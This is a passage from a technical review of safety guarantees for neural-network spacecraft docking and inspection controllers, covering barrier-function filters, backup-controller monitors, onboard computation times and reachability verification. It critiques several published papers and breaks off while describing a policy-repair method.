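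Dunlap and colleagues start from 0.0833 m/s² and subtract 3n² times 1,000 m for the tidal term and 2n times 1 m/s for the Coriolis terms, which leaves 0.078 m/s². The Coriolis terms count here because they produce an acceleration along the line to the chief when the spacecraft moves sideways.

For a keep-out sphere, the deduction is larger than necessary by about 5% of the thrust. The tidal term pushes the deputy away from the chief, and any sideways motion also increases the distance. In a non-rotating frame, the only natural acceleration is the difference in gravity between the two spacecraft, which pulls the deputy towards the chief by at most n²r, or 0.001 m/s² at 1 km.

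The same value of a is slightly too high for that paper's second barrier, which keeps the deputy within 1,000 m of the chief. Here the outward effects reduce the inward acceleration available to the deputy, and the formula leaves out the effect of sideways motion. A deputy at the outer edge, directly above the chief and moving at 1 m/s both along the track and across it, is guaranteed only 0.076 m/s² of inward acceleration. Using 0.076 for a would correct the error.

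Dunlap and colleagues set R to 10 m, the sum of two 5 m collision radii. At 1 m from the keep-out sphere, the barrier allows a closing speed of 0.40 m/s, while the speed limit allows only 0.22 m/s. The barrier is stricter only in the last 0.3 m. With 10 mN thrusters, if we ignore the orbital terms, the barrier is stricter at every distance, because a deputy closing at the speed limit needs more room to stop than it has.

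Another way to bring thrust into the barrier condition is a *high-order barrier*, which Parikh and colleagues use to keep small satellites away from a tumbling object modeled as an ellipsoid. The filter takes a position-only function h, defines ψ = dh/dt + α₁(h), and enforces the barrier condition on ψ instead of h. For the sphere, α₁(h) = kh limits the closing speed to k(r − R). The braking this requires is k²(r − R), which grows with distance, so k has to be small enough for the farthest point. To cover 150 m with 0.078 m/s², k can be at most 0.024 per second, which limits the deputy's closing speed to 0.024 m/s at 1 m from the sphere. The stopping-distance barrier allows about 17 times that speed at the same distance with the same thrusters.

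A deputy has to enter the keep-out sphere to dock, so a docking controller must ensure progress as well as safety. In *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, Breeden and Panagou (2021) treat docking as reaching a small set of states within given tolerances, because disturbances prevent the deputy from settling at a single point. Their controller guarantees both safety and docking in finite time for any disturbance within a known bound. They tested it in simulation on an asteroid landing and a docking in low Earth orbit.

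### One check per second

The barrier condition applies at a single instant, but the standard task holds each command for one second. A command that satisfies the condition when it is issued can still let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit before the second is over.

Suppose the deputy is close to the chief and moving at exactly 0.2 m/s. The condition restricts only thrust along the direction of flight, so a full sideways burn satisfies it with only slight added braking. One second later, the speed is √(0.2² + 0.083²) = 0.217 m/s. If the deputy flies at 45° to the thruster axes, thrust along both axes can combine to accelerate it sideways at 0.118 m/s². The speed then reaches 0.232 m/s, which is 16% over the limit even though the filter enforced the condition correctly.

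The choice of α can make this worse. With γ = 10 per second, the barrier condition allows a deputy 0.0083 m/s below the limit to accelerate forwards at about full thrust, which would put it 0.075 m/s over the limit after one second. For a one-second hold, γ should not exceed 1 per second.

One remedy is a *sampling margin*: the filter enforces the condition on h − δ instead of h, as if the limit were lower by δ. With γ = 1 per second, the velocity along the original direction of flight is then at most 0.2 − δ after one step. Sideways thrust adds at most 0.118 m/s at right angles to it. The total stays within the limit if

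(0.2 − δ)² + 0.118² ≤ 0.2²

which gives δ = 0.038 m/s. Rounding up to 0.04 covers the orbital terms and the moments between checks. The price is a fifth of the permitted speed near the chief, though farther out a smaller margin is enough.

Checking more often also helps, because the sideways overshoot shrinks with the square of the time step. At five checks per second, it falls from 0.032 to 0.0014 m/s.

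An easier solution is to use the exact one-second update. The filter can then constrain the next state instead of a rate of change, requiring that |v_next| ≤ 0.2 + 2n·r_next. The affine map in the previous section gives both v_next and r_next. The constraint is no longer linear in thrust, because it involves the length of a vector, but it becomes convex if we replace r_next with a linear underestimate, the next position's component along the current line from the chief. Standard solvers handle convex problems reliably.

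Within a step, the velocity changes almost in a straight line, so the speed is highest at the start or the end. The speed limit can dip by about 0.0005 m/s in between. A margin of 0.001 m/s, 40 times smaller than before, is therefore enough, and gentle braking still satisfies the constraint.

Infrequent checks affect the keep-out barrier more. That barrier is the stricter rule over only 0.3 m, and a deputy moving at 0.22 m/s covers most of that distance in a one-second control step. A filter that runs once a second would need to enlarge the keep-out sphere by a similar amount.

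Measurement error also weakens the guarantee, because the filter may check a state that the deputy isn't in. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew quadrotors in a cage as stand-ins for spacecraft. The filter enforced six barriers and ran 2.5 to 5 times per second of simulated time. In one experiment, a deliberately bad controller pushed the deputy towards the chief. When the filter received the simulated state, the simulated deputy stopped at the 10 m boundary. When it received motion-capture measurements of the quadrotor, the deputy entered the forbidden sphere and then settled near the boundary. The deputy recovered because the barrier condition requires the filter to make h increase when h is negative, since −α(h) is then positive.

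Parikh and colleagues widened their keep-out regions according to the uncertainty in the position estimates. Of 500 simulated runs, 97.6% had no violation. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds with estimated states. A hard bound on the estimation error could restore a guarantee, but it would require a further margin.

### Several barriers at once

A proof that each barrier can be kept on its own does not show that one thrust command can satisfy them all. But the speed limit and the keep-out sphere require much the same thrust when the deputy is closing on the chief, because thrusting outwards also slows the deputy.

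The barriers for two keep-out regions can conflict, even with the standard thrusters. Suppose a deputy is moving along one of its thruster axes at 0.18 m/s, and the surfaces of two large spheres are 10 cm away, one at 45° to the left of its path and the other at 45° to the right. It closes on each at 0.125 m/s, the most the stopping-distance barrier allows at that distance. Each barrier requires an acceleration of 0.078 m/s² away from its sphere. To satisfy both, the deputy would need 0.110 m/s² straight backwards, but the thruster can supply only 0.083 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. Even at full braking, the deputy ends up about 3 cm inside both spheres.

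This is close to what went wrong in the 2023 inspection study, in which five deputies examined one chief. Among other things, the filter had to keep the deputies apart, within 1,000 m of the chief and below the speed limit. It also had to keep their sensors from pointing at the Sun, even if one deputy turned to look at another. Dunlap and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each, first with a single filter for all five deputies and then with a separate filter on each.

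The single filter kept every rule in every run. The separate filters succeeded in 90.95% of runs, and every failure involved the rule about the Sun when one deputy looks at another. The barrier for that rule assumes that each deputy can brake at the maximum rate, which may not be possible when a deputy must also obey a second rule. Without the Sun rule, the separate filters also succeeded in every run.

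The perfect score is good evidence, but not proof, that the barriers are always compatible. At 95% confidence, 2,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%. The primary controller was also switched off in these runs, so they did not test the filter against a controller that pushes the spacecraft towards unsafe states. A separate 3,000-second simulation used an aggressive controller to test this, and the filter again kept every rule.

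A proof that the barriers are compatible would have to show that in every safe state, at least one admissible thrust satisfies all of them. This is easy to check for a single state because the constraints are linear in thrust. Covering every safe state requires a search over six variables per deputy, which can't be done by hand, although the proof for the speed limit alone can.

Some rules do not fit into the program. A cap on total fuel is one, because a deputy that has reached the cap can no longer maneuver to obey the other rules. Dunlap and colleagues handle the cap by switching to a backup controller that steers the deputy onto a closed coast ellipse before it reaches the cap. More generally, a filter can define its safe set by simulating a backup trajectory instead of using a formula. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* recommends the formula where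 one is available, because it is faster to compute.

### Learning a less conservative barrier

Barrier filters make the smallest correction at each moment, even if a different one would save fuel later. They can also be too conservative, because a barrier designed for the worst case excludes states from which the deputy could still recover.

*Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wijayatunga, Wallace et al., 2026) addresses both problems with networks trained by PPO. It starts with an *input-constrained barrier*, which uses the original rule to build a sequence of functions. Each new function accounts for the worst effect that any admissible thrust could have on the previous one. The states where all the functions are non-negative form an inner safe set, and the thrusters can provably keep the spacecraft inside it.

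In the first stage, a network sets how fast the barrier value h may fall, a rate that is normally a fixed constant. This does not move the edge of the inner set, where h still must not decrease. The network can therefore change how the deputy approaches the edge but cannot let it cross, so the continuous-time guarantee still holds.

The second stage handles states that obey the original rule but lie outside the inner set. A network adds a learned term to the barrier, intended to bring the deputy back into that set. The paper gives no proof that the thrusters can keep this combined function non-negative, so "safety-guaranteed" in the title applies only to the first stage.

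Their docking test differs from the standard task. The deputy has a mass of 1,000 kg and up to 250 N of thrust, so its maximum acceleration is three times the standard value. It approaches a port on a target that turns at 0.6° per second and must stay within 10° of the docking axis. The filter runs every half second.

| Filter | Runs without a failure | Median fuel measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed barrier | 88 of 100 | 0.72 |
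| First stage | 88 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Both stages | 95 of 100 | 0.64 |

The first stage cut median fuel use by 11% and, as expected, recovered no additional starts. The second stage recovered seven of the 12 failures, but some of those runs used a lot of fuel, so the 99th percentile of the fuel measure rose from 0.78 to 1.00.

It is somewhat unclear what the test covered, because the problem description starts the deputy 100 m from the target, but the list of initial conditions gives 500 m. From rest at 500 m, the deputy could not reach the target, since even full thrust for the whole 50-second run would carry it only 312 m.

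The simulation uses nonlinear gravity instead of the CW equations. The printed equations divide by the cube of the distance between the two spacecraft, but they should use the deputy's distance from the Earth's centre. This is presumably a misprint, since it would make the gravity term far too large.

The program lets the solver raise the permitted rate of fall, at a penalty, when the constraint is hard to satisfy. In continuous time this is harmless, because the rate is multiplied by h, which is zero at the boundary. But when each control input is held for half a second, a high rate allows the same kind of overshoot as a large γ does in the standard task.

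The gaps are far longer in the same paper's inspection test. The deputy alternates burns of up to 90 seconds with coasts of one to three hours, and the filter solves its program once before each burn. The learned version raised the average inspection score by 85% over 48 simulated hours. But a coast can last almost two orbits, and a condition on the rate of change of h at the start of a burn does not constrain where the deputy will be when the coast ends. Safety over such a coast depends on the whole unpowered path, so that path has to be checked in advance.

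## Backup controllers: proving that a safe way out always exists

A barrier function requires a formula for the safe set and does not cover long coasts. A backup controller addresses both problems through prediction. If a simple controller could take over in the next state and keep the deputy safe from then on, that state is safe, even if nobody can write a formula for the set of all such states.

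### From one safe escape to the next

The monitor runs the same check at every control step:

1. It uses the one-second update to predict the state that the policy's command would produce.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. It accepts the command if every simulated state obeys the rules and the last one lies in a *terminal set*, a set of safe states that the deputy never leaves under the backup controller.
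4. If the check fails, it sends the backup controller's command to the thrusters instead.

The proof that this works forever is by induction. Suppose the backup controller has a safe path from the deputy's current state into the terminal set. If the monitor accepts the policy's command, the check has found such a path from the next state. If the monitor rejects the command, the deputy flies the first second of its existing path, and the remainder leads from the next state into the terminal set. The remainder is one second shorter than the check requires, but the deputy can stay in the terminal set for the extra second. In both cases the next state also has a safe path, so if the starting state has one, every later state does.

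The argument holds for any policy, even one that outputs random commands, but it depends on the terminal set being invariant. Without invariance, each rejection would use up one second of checked path and add nothing at the end. After enough rejections in a row, the deputy would be flying beyond anything the monitor had checked.

The guarantee also requires a starting state that has a safe path, because the monitor can't create one. The deputy must then follow the simulated path, so errors in the model, the measurements or the thrusters weaken the guarantee. A poor backup controller makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary, because it fails the check from states that a better one could handle, but it does not make the deputy unsafe.

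### Predicting the backup's path

A common backup controller is linear feedback, which applies a thrust acceleration of −Ke, where e is the difference between the deputy's state and the desired one and K is a fixed matrix of gains. If the desired state is coasting, e also obeys the CW equations. With zero-order hold, each step multiplies e by Φ − ΓK, so after j steps e is (Φ − ΓK)^j times its initial value. If the controller reacts continuously, e after time t is the matrix exponential exp((A − BK)t) times its initial value. Engineers can compute these matrices before the flight, so the monitor needs only one matrix-vector multiplication to predict e at each future time.

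These formulas hold only while the feedback commands no more than 1 N along each axis. If the controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of velocity error, the thrust saturates at an error of 0.17 m/s, and an error that large is likely in an emergency. The closed loop is then nonlinear, and no fixed matrix gives the state at a later time.

The monitor can still simulate the path one step at a time by computing the command, cutting it to 1 N where necessary, and applying Φ and Γ, which are exact for any constant thrust. Saturation therefore makes the simulation slower but no less accurate. It also invalidates the usual proof that linear feedback converges, but the monitor doesn't rely on that proof because it simulates the saturated path directly.

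### Closed coast ellipses as terminal sets

A deputy needs no thrust to stay on a closed coast ellipse, so the backup controller can switch the engines off once the deputy gets there. The path repeats every 6,118 seconds, so a rule that depends only on position and velocity will always hold if it holds throughout one orbit.

The check needs few samples. On an ellipse that reaches 50 m above the chief, the deputy's top speed is 0.10 m/s. If samples are a minute apart, the deputy can come at most 3.1 m closer to the chief between samples than it was at the nearest one. About 102 samples with a 3.1 m margin therefore cover the whole orbit.

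For the speed limit, algebra replaces the samples. A planar ellipse centred on the chief satisfies two conditions:

vx = ny/2 and vy = −2nx

The second is the drift-free condition, and the first puts the centre at the chief. With the engines off, vy + 2nx never changes, and vx − ny/2 changes at the rate 3n²x + 1.5n·vy, which is zero when vy = −2nx. A deputy that satisfies both conditions therefore continues to do so. Its speed satisfies

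4n²r² − |v|² = 4n²(x² + y²) − (4n²x² + n²y²/4) = (15/4)n²y²

The right side is never negative, so the speed never exceeds 2nr, as claimed earlier. The speed equals 2nr where y = 0, because the right side is zero there, so 2n is the smallest slope that allows coasting on centred ellipses of every size.

Cross-track motion can make the deputy's speed exceed the 2nr bound. If the deputy also oscillates through the orbital plane with amplitude Z, its cross-track speed reaches nZ as it crosses the plane. If it crosses at the top of an ellipse of half-height b, where r = b, its total speed is n√(4b² + Z²), which is more than 2nr. With b = 50 m and Z = 100 m, the speed is 0.145 m/s, while 2nr is 0.103 m/s.

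The excess is at most nZ, so the 0.2 m/s offset in the speed limit covers it for any cross-track amplitude Z up to 195 m, which includes every ellipse that stays within 150 m of the chief. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* uses a slope of 4n in its proof about these ellipses. Without the offset, a slope of kn allows cross-track amplitudes up to b√(k² − 4) whatever the timing of the oscillation, which is about 3.5b for a slope of 4n and zero for 2n.

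The backup controller also has to reach the ellipse safely. Suppose it thrusts directly against the difference between the deputy's velocity and the velocity that the ellipse requires at that point. Within 150 m, the deputy moves at up to 0.51 m/s and the ellipse requires up to 0.31 m/s, so the difference is at most 0.82 m/s and full thrust removes it in about ten seconds. If the deputy is at the speed limit, this thrust slows it by at least 0.020 m/s², and the barrier proof showed that 0.001 m/s² is enough to keep planar motion within the limit. Every planar state within 150 m that obeys the speed limit therefore has a path to a centred ellipse that also obeys it.

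Collision rules exclude some of these ellipses. On a centred ellipse, the deputy's closest approach to the chief is b = √(x² + y²/4), which is half its starting distance if it starts directly ahead. A deputy that enters a centred ellipse from 15 m ahead would pass 7.5 m above the chief, inside a keep-out sphere of 10 m radius. To prevent this, the monitor would have to stop the policy's approach along the track at about 20 m.

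A point of rest directly ahead of the chief is a coast ellipse of zero size. If the terminal set includes such points, the policy can approach to within about 10.3 m of the chief, which leaves it 0.3 m to stop from 0.22 m/s. So the choice of terminal set can restrict the policy more than the thrusters do.

Another difficulty is that the set of centred ellipses has no thickness. Linear feedback approaches an ellipse but never quite reaches it, and an error of 1 mm/s in vy + 2nx makes the deputy drift 18 m per orbit once the engines are off. In the planar model, the backup controller can reach an ellipse exactly with its last burn, because the two conditions on the next state are linear equations in the two thrust components. This works only if its measurements are perfect.

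One remedy is to surround each ellipse with a tube of nearby states and use feedback control to keep the deputy inside it. Frey, Petersen and Leve (2017), in *Constrained Spacecraft Relative Motion Planning Exploiting Periodic Natural Motion Trajectories and Invariance*, built a planner from such tubes. It searches a network of closed coasting paths, using conditions on the tubes to determine which paths the deputy can move between without breaking a constraint. A tube tolerates small errors, but keeping the deputy inside it requires working thrusters, which coasting along an exact ellipse does not.

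### Four ways to build the monitor

The monitor described above switches to the backup controller when its check fails, while the filters in the previous section make the smallest safe change to the policy's command. Both methods can use either an explicit safe set, defined by a formula, or a simulated one, defined by backup trajectories. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* implements all four combinations for three-dimensional docking with velocity constraints.

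| Design | Response near the edge of the safe set | What its designer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Backup controller takes over | The backup keeps the deputy inside the set |
| Explicit optimising | Smallest change to the command | In every safe state, some admissible thrust satisfies all the barrier conditions |
| Simulated switching | Backup controller takes over | The backup keeps the deputy inside the terminal set |
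| Simulated optimising | Smallest change to the command | The backup keeps the deputy inside the terminal set, and the optimisation always has a solution |

The explicit designs require more work before the flight, because the designer must find an invariant set that is not too small. The simulated designs do much of that work during the flight instead. In the comparison, the simulated optimising filter took 13.33 times as long to compute as the explicit switching filter.

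Much of the extra computation in the simulated optimising design comes from its constraints. Each simulated state adds its own constraints, which depend on how far a change in the present state would shift that simulated state. With unsaturated linear feedback, this sensitivity is the same matrix used for the prediction, so engineers can compute it in advance. Once the thrust saturates, the filter must compute it along each trajectory.

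Simulated switching has a different drawback, which *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* calls chattering. The policy pushes the deputy towards the edge of the safe set until the check fails and the backup controller pulls it back. The check then passes, and the policy pushes again. The induction still holds, but the thrusters keep reversing and the deputy may make no progress.

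One way to prevent this is to *latch* the backup, so that the policy does not regain control as soon as the check passes. In their 2023 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues latch the backup that enforces the fuel cap. Latching suits a rule that the deputy can't recover from breaking, but a single unnecessary intervention could end an otherwise good docking attempt.

The choice also matters during training. Hamilton and colleagues trained policies with each of the four designs and found that they learned best with explicit switching. A good filter for training isn't necessarily the best one to fly, because smooth corrections matter more in orbit.

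### Computing times on space processors

A monitor can protect the deputy only if it finishes computing in time. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time*, timed policies and optimising filters on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant computer, the Unibap iX10. The task was to inspect a chief, using the standard mass, thrust and mean motion, with six barriers. The table gives the results for the iX10. The typical time is the mean of the middle half of 10,000 runs.

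| Computation | Typical time | Longest observed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, two layers of 256 neurons | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Explicit filter | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Simulated filter, 2 states over 20 s | 0.5 ms | 0.81 ms |
| Simulated filter, 20 states over 20 s | 5.6 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Filter that constrains the state 1 s ahead | 4 ms | 17.4 s |

The simulation-based filter's computation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states it simulates, at about 0.28 ms per state. At that rate, simulating a whole orbit in one-second steps would take about 1.7 s, which is longer than the control step. Simulating ten seconds and then checking that the deputy is on a safe ellipse would take about 3 ms. A suitable terminal set therefore makes the check both fast enough to use and valid for all time.

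The typical time in the last row can mislead, because that filter's general nonlinear solver usually finishes in milliseconds but sometimes takes many seconds. With other settings, it ran until the 60-second cut-off. The convex version of the one-second speed constraint in the previous section would not need this kind of solver, so these times do not rule that version out.

Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the task needs at most ten control updates per second and conclude that every design except the one with the nonlinear solver is fast enough. But in their results for the commercial boards, one run of the explicit filter took 148 ms and one run of the simulated filter took 543 ms, both longer than the 100 ms that ten updates per second allows. The 543 ms figure may be a mistake, because its whole row is suspiciously close to the nonlinear solver's results on the same board. Both runs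 would still fit within the standard task's one-second step.

The explicit filter typically took 3 to 7 ms on the commercial boards, far longer than on the iX10. But the iX10 ran C++ and the other boards ran Python, so the difference does not show that the iX10 has the faster processor.

These results partly answer the objection by Arora and colleagues that monitors need too much computation for small satellites. On the iX10, the explicit filter takes about five times as long as the policy alone, but the two together typically finish in about 0.15 ms. However, the iX10 can draw almost 40 W, which may be more than a small satellite can supply, and the tests did not include a fully radiation-hardened processor. A strict guarantee would also need a proven upper bound on the computation time, and the tests provide only the longest observed time.

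### Checking only a few minutes ahead

Some monitors omit the terminal set and check a fixed period instead. Hamilton and colleagues define a simulated safe set this way, requiring only that the backup trajectory satisfy the safety constraints until a chosen end time. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* simulates only five seconds. Full thrust can change each velocity component by 0.42 m/s in that time, about half the change required to reach a centred ellipse from the worst planar start, so the simulation alone can't always show that the deputy reaches one.

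Dunlap and colleagues look further ahead to guard against engine failure. Their filter requires that the deputy be able to coast for the next 500 seconds without a collision, and it computes the coasting path from the exact CW solution. They acknowledge that only an unlimited horizon would guarantee safety for all time.

The 500-second check proves that if the engines fail at any moment when the check holds, the deputy will not collide for at least 500 seconds. Operators have that long to restart the engines or move the chief. The check does not prove that the deputy is safe after that.

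For example, suppose the engines fail when the deputy is 100 m ahead of the chief, rising at 0.026 m/s and not moving along the track. After 500 seconds, it is still about 94 m from the chief, so it passes the check easily. But its closed coast ellipse runs through the chief, so it enters a 10 m keep-out sphere after about 45 minutes and reaches the chief after 51.

The induction also fails, because one second later the check covers a new second at the end of the path, so a state that passed can coast into one that fails. With working engines, this is rarely a problem in the standard task. A velocity change of about 0.02 m/s, or a quarter of a second of full thrust, is enough to shift where the deputy will be in 500 seconds by 10 m. But the coasting check does not establish that the thrusters can make that correction.

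A condition on the end of the coast can close the gap. Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, in *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees*, trained a policy that makes brief burns and coasts between them. Before each burn, their monitor changes the policy's choice as little as possible to meet two requirements. The deputy must stay outside a keep-out sphere for at least one orbit, and by the end of that period it must be either on a closed path or drifting away for good.

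Their second option needs a precise test, because a drifting deputy still loops back and forth along the track. Let ρ be the keep-out radius, b the half-height of the loops and yc the along-track position of their centre. The deputy is permanently clear if

|yc| ≥ ρ + 2b and |yc| is increasing

Each loop extends 2b on either side of its centre, so every later loop lies farther away. The constraint in the paper's main text matches this test, but the last step of its derivation in the appendix has a reversed sign. As written, the appendix version would accept a deputy that is far ahead of the chief and slowly drifting towards it.

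The test rejects slow drifts. Suppose a centred ellipse reaches 50 m above the chief, the keep-out radius is 20 m and the monitor predicts motion one orbit ahead. To pass, the deputy must either not drift or drift at least 120 m in that orbit. Even a drift of 1 m per orbit would eventually carry the end of the ellipse into the keep-out sphere.

This monitor's backup controller coasts without firing the engines. Once the monitor has accepted a coast that is safe forever, skipping the next burn is always safe, so the induction doesn't depend on the engines working. However, the monitor checks the path only at sampled times. A later check samples different points and could reject a coast that an earlier one accepted, even though the coast is still safe.

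Stephenson and colleagues tested the same 1,000 starts with and without the monitor, in a simulation that included air drag and the effect of Earth's equatorial bulge. They set the keep-out radius to 20 m and spaced the samples so that the deputy could come at most 10 m closer from one sample to the next. With the monitor, collisions fell from two to none, and the share of runs that completed the inspection rose from 98.0% to 99.3%. The monitor changed 5.6% of the burns, and average fuel use fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6 m/s of total velocity change.

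With only two collisions in 1,000 runs, the difference is weak evidence for the monitor, so the case for it rests mainly on the proof. That proof covers unlimited time only under the CW equations. Each check took about a second on average, 100 times as long as running the policy. That would be too slow for the standard task's one-second steps, but this policy's burns are hundreds to thousands of seconds apart.

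## Reachable sets: following every trajectory of a neural docking controller

Reachability analysis follows every path from a set of starting states at once, whereas a monitor's backup check follows one path at a time from the deputy's current state. Engineers run the analysis before the flight, with the policy controlling the deputy in the model. If the model is right and none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe from all of those starting states without a monitor.

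### One step of the computation

Most tools repeat four operations for each control step:

1. Enclose the deputy's possible states in a simple shape, such as a box with one interval per variable.
2. Bound the thrust that the network can command anywhere in that shape.
3. Apply the one-second update to the states and the thrust bounds, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Check the new shape for unsafe states, then start again from it.

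Each operation may add states that the deputy can't reach, but it must never leave out one that the deputy can reach.

With the CW equations, the third operation adds very little error on its own, because the one-second update maps a box exactly onto a slanted shape. If the deputy coasts from the competition's starting box and the tool replaces the slanted shape with a new box every second, the velocity intervals are less than 1% too wide after 40 seconds. The error builds up, and after 850 seconds the intervals are about four times too wide.

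The network's output is harder to bound. At the nearest corner of the competition's box, a deputy flying towards the chief at 0.396 m/s is only 0.007 m/s below the speed limit. If a tool assumes only that each thrust component is at most 1 N, the speed one second later could be up to 0.51 m/s, so the proof fails at its first step. The tool has to bound each thrust component to within about 0.05 N if the policy coasts at that corner, but looser bounds are enough if the policy brakes there.

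### Losing the link between state and command

Even perfect bounds on the thrust can be useless if the tool does not track which command belongs to which state. For example, a deputy moving along a line might start with a velocity between −0.01 and 0.01 m/s. Its policy brakes with an acceleration of −0.5v, so the velocity halves every second, ignoring the orbital terms.

The commands for this interval have exact bounds of −0.005 and 0.005 m/s². But a tool that combines any velocity with any command in their respective intervals will pair 0.01 m/s with +0.005 m/s², which the policy would never command at that velocity. The tool therefore computes the next velocity interval as ±0.015 m/s instead of ±0.005 m/s. This overestimation recurs at every step.

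| Time | Actual velocity range | Range computed from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | ±0.01 m/s | ±0.01 m/s |
| 2 s | ±0.0025 m/s | ±0.023 m/s |
| 4 s | ±0.0006 m/s | ±0.051 m/s |
| 6 s | ±0.0002 m/s | ±0.11 m/s |
| 8 s | ±0.00004 m/s | ±0.26 m/s |

After eight seconds the deputy is practically at rest, but the computed range includes speeds above the limit near the chief.

One remedy is to cut the starting box into smaller ones. In this example, halving the width of the box delays the failure by less than two seconds. With four state variables, halving every width also multiplies the number of boxes by 16.

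Bounding the command by functions of the state works better. Suppose the tool shows that the acceleration lies between −0.5v − e and −0.5v + e, for some small error e. If the velocity range is ±w at one step, it is ±(0.5w + e) at the next, and over time it settles at ±2e. With e = 0.001 m/s², the computed range stays near ±0.002 m/s however long the flight lasts.

Tools differ in how much of this information they carry from one step to the next. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses *Taylor models*, each of which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The tool passes the Taylor model through the network layer by layer and then through the dynamics, so the result after many steps is still a function of where the deputy started.

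The error intervals can also grow, because enclosing a slanted shape in a box at every step adds states outside the shape. This is known as the *wrapping effect*. Within the network, POLAR-Express reduces it by storing the matrices that act on an error interval and multiplying them together before converting the result to an interval.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats the whole flight as one large computation, in which the network and the dynamics appear once per time step. Its tool, CLIPPER, normally computes one box per step. When a box is too loose for the proof, CLIPPER returns to it and bounds the state by linear functions of the starting state, which restores the links between variables and between steps. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem, at any time step and not just at the start, and tries each part separately.

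### What the tools have proved about docking

The results below all concern the speed limit, with the standard task's mass, thrust and mean motion.

| Year and tool | Starting x and y | Starting velocity per axis | Steps | Policy | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, JuliaReach | a box 2 m wide | within ±0.01 m/s | 40 | tanh, two layers of 256 | Yes |
| 2023, POLAR-Express | 24 to 26 m | exactly −0.1378 m/s | 120 | tanh, two layers of 64 | Yes |
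| 2025, all competition entrants | 70 to 106 m | within ±0.28 m/s | 40 | tanh, two layers of 256 | No |
| 2026, CORA in the competition | 70 to 106 m | within ±0.28 m/s | 40 | tanh, two layers of 256 | No |
| 2026, CLIPPER | 70 to 106 m | within ±0.28 m/s | 40 | tanh, two layers of 256 | No |
| 2026, ReachECO | 70 to 120 m | within ±0.28 m/s | over 850 | three policies with one command per cell | Yes, until docking |

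The 2023 problem is much easier than the competition's. Every trajectory starts with the same velocity, so the starting set is a two-dimensional square instead of a four-dimensional box. The deputy also starts at least 0.075 m/s below the limit, about ten times the smallest margin in the competition's box.

Wang and colleagues tried seven tools on the docking controller. CORA finished in 34 seconds, JuliaReach in 37 and POLAR-Express in 45. Verisig 2.0 and a combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* each ran for more than 50 minutes without producing an answer. NNV stopped without an answer after 74 seconds, and RINO crashed.

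These results only partly support the idea that a tool has to track how the command depends on the state. Wang and colleagues put POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 in the group that tracks this dependence, and JuliaReach and CORA in the group that mainly encloses ranges. One tool from the first group failed, and two from the second were faster than POLAR-Express. But the grouping is debatable, since Akinwande and colleagues describe CORA as handling the network and the dynamics together.

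A proof also depends on the software that computes it being correct. Wang and colleagues found problems with CORA's results on two of the other benchmarks. In one, the computed sets did not contain all the simulated flights, as a correct enclosure would. They report no such problem on docking, where two other tools reached the same conclusion.

The docking model adds the speed limit to the state as a fifth variable. The printed equation for the limit's rate of change has the limit itself in the denominator, where the distance to the chief belongs. With that equation, the limit would drop below the deputy's speed within two seconds. Three tools proved that the deputy stays within the limit for 120 seconds, so the error is probably only in the text.

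### The competition's docking network

The competition's own problem is still open. Kresse and colleagues report that no entrant in 2025 could certify the full starting box, and the 2026 competition report lists CORA's result as unknown.

CLIPPER is the most recent attempt. Akinwande and colleagues ran it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition and got usable results on 10, more than with any other tool they tested, but docking was one of the two exceptions. CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach also failed on docking, and two older tools could not handle the controller's smooth tanh units. The published table uses the same symbol for software errors and overly loose bounds, so it is unclear which occurred.

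Docking's small gain from the new method is unsurprising, because much of that method deals with nonlinear dynamics and docking's dynamics are linear. CLIPPER can tighten its bounds by splitting the range of either a state variable or a neuron's input. On the competition problems, its selection rule always chose state variables, which Akinwande and colleagues explain by saying that most of the error came from the dynamics. That explanation can't hold for docking, where the error comes from 512 tanh units, so splitting neurons might help there.

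A successful proof would also have covered only the moments at which the policy acts, which is less than the competition intends. The competition states the problem in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues followed the organisers' guidance and used Euler steps for all the tools. CLIPPER accepts a set of possible disturbances at each step, but for docking that set contains only zero. To cover the exact one-second update, that set would have to allow for the 4 cm that a full-thrust burn moves the deputy within the step.

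Kresse and colleagues simulated 1,000 flights of the competition's network from within their own larger starting box and saw no violations. When the flights started from a circle of radius 130 m around the chief, 4.8% broke a safety rule. The benchmark therefore requires a proof for a region where the network seems to behave well, and that proof would not cover the starting points that lead to violations.

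### Repairing a policy until the proof succeeds

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, avoids having to bound a network by using policies that give one constant command per cell of the state space. Each policy is still a trained network, but it runs as a logic circuit built from small lookup tables. The researchers trained three such policies with PPO for two million steps each.

Each cell has one command, so the analysis never pairs a state with a command the controller wouldn't issue there. The tool cuts each box along the cell boundaries, looks up the command for each piece and moves the piece with the exact CW solution. To keep the number of boxes manageable, it merges boxes in the same cell into a larger one, which adds unreachable states. If a merged box fails the safety check, the tool repeats the step without merging to find out whether the added states caused the failure.

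When a failure remains, ReachECO changes the policy:

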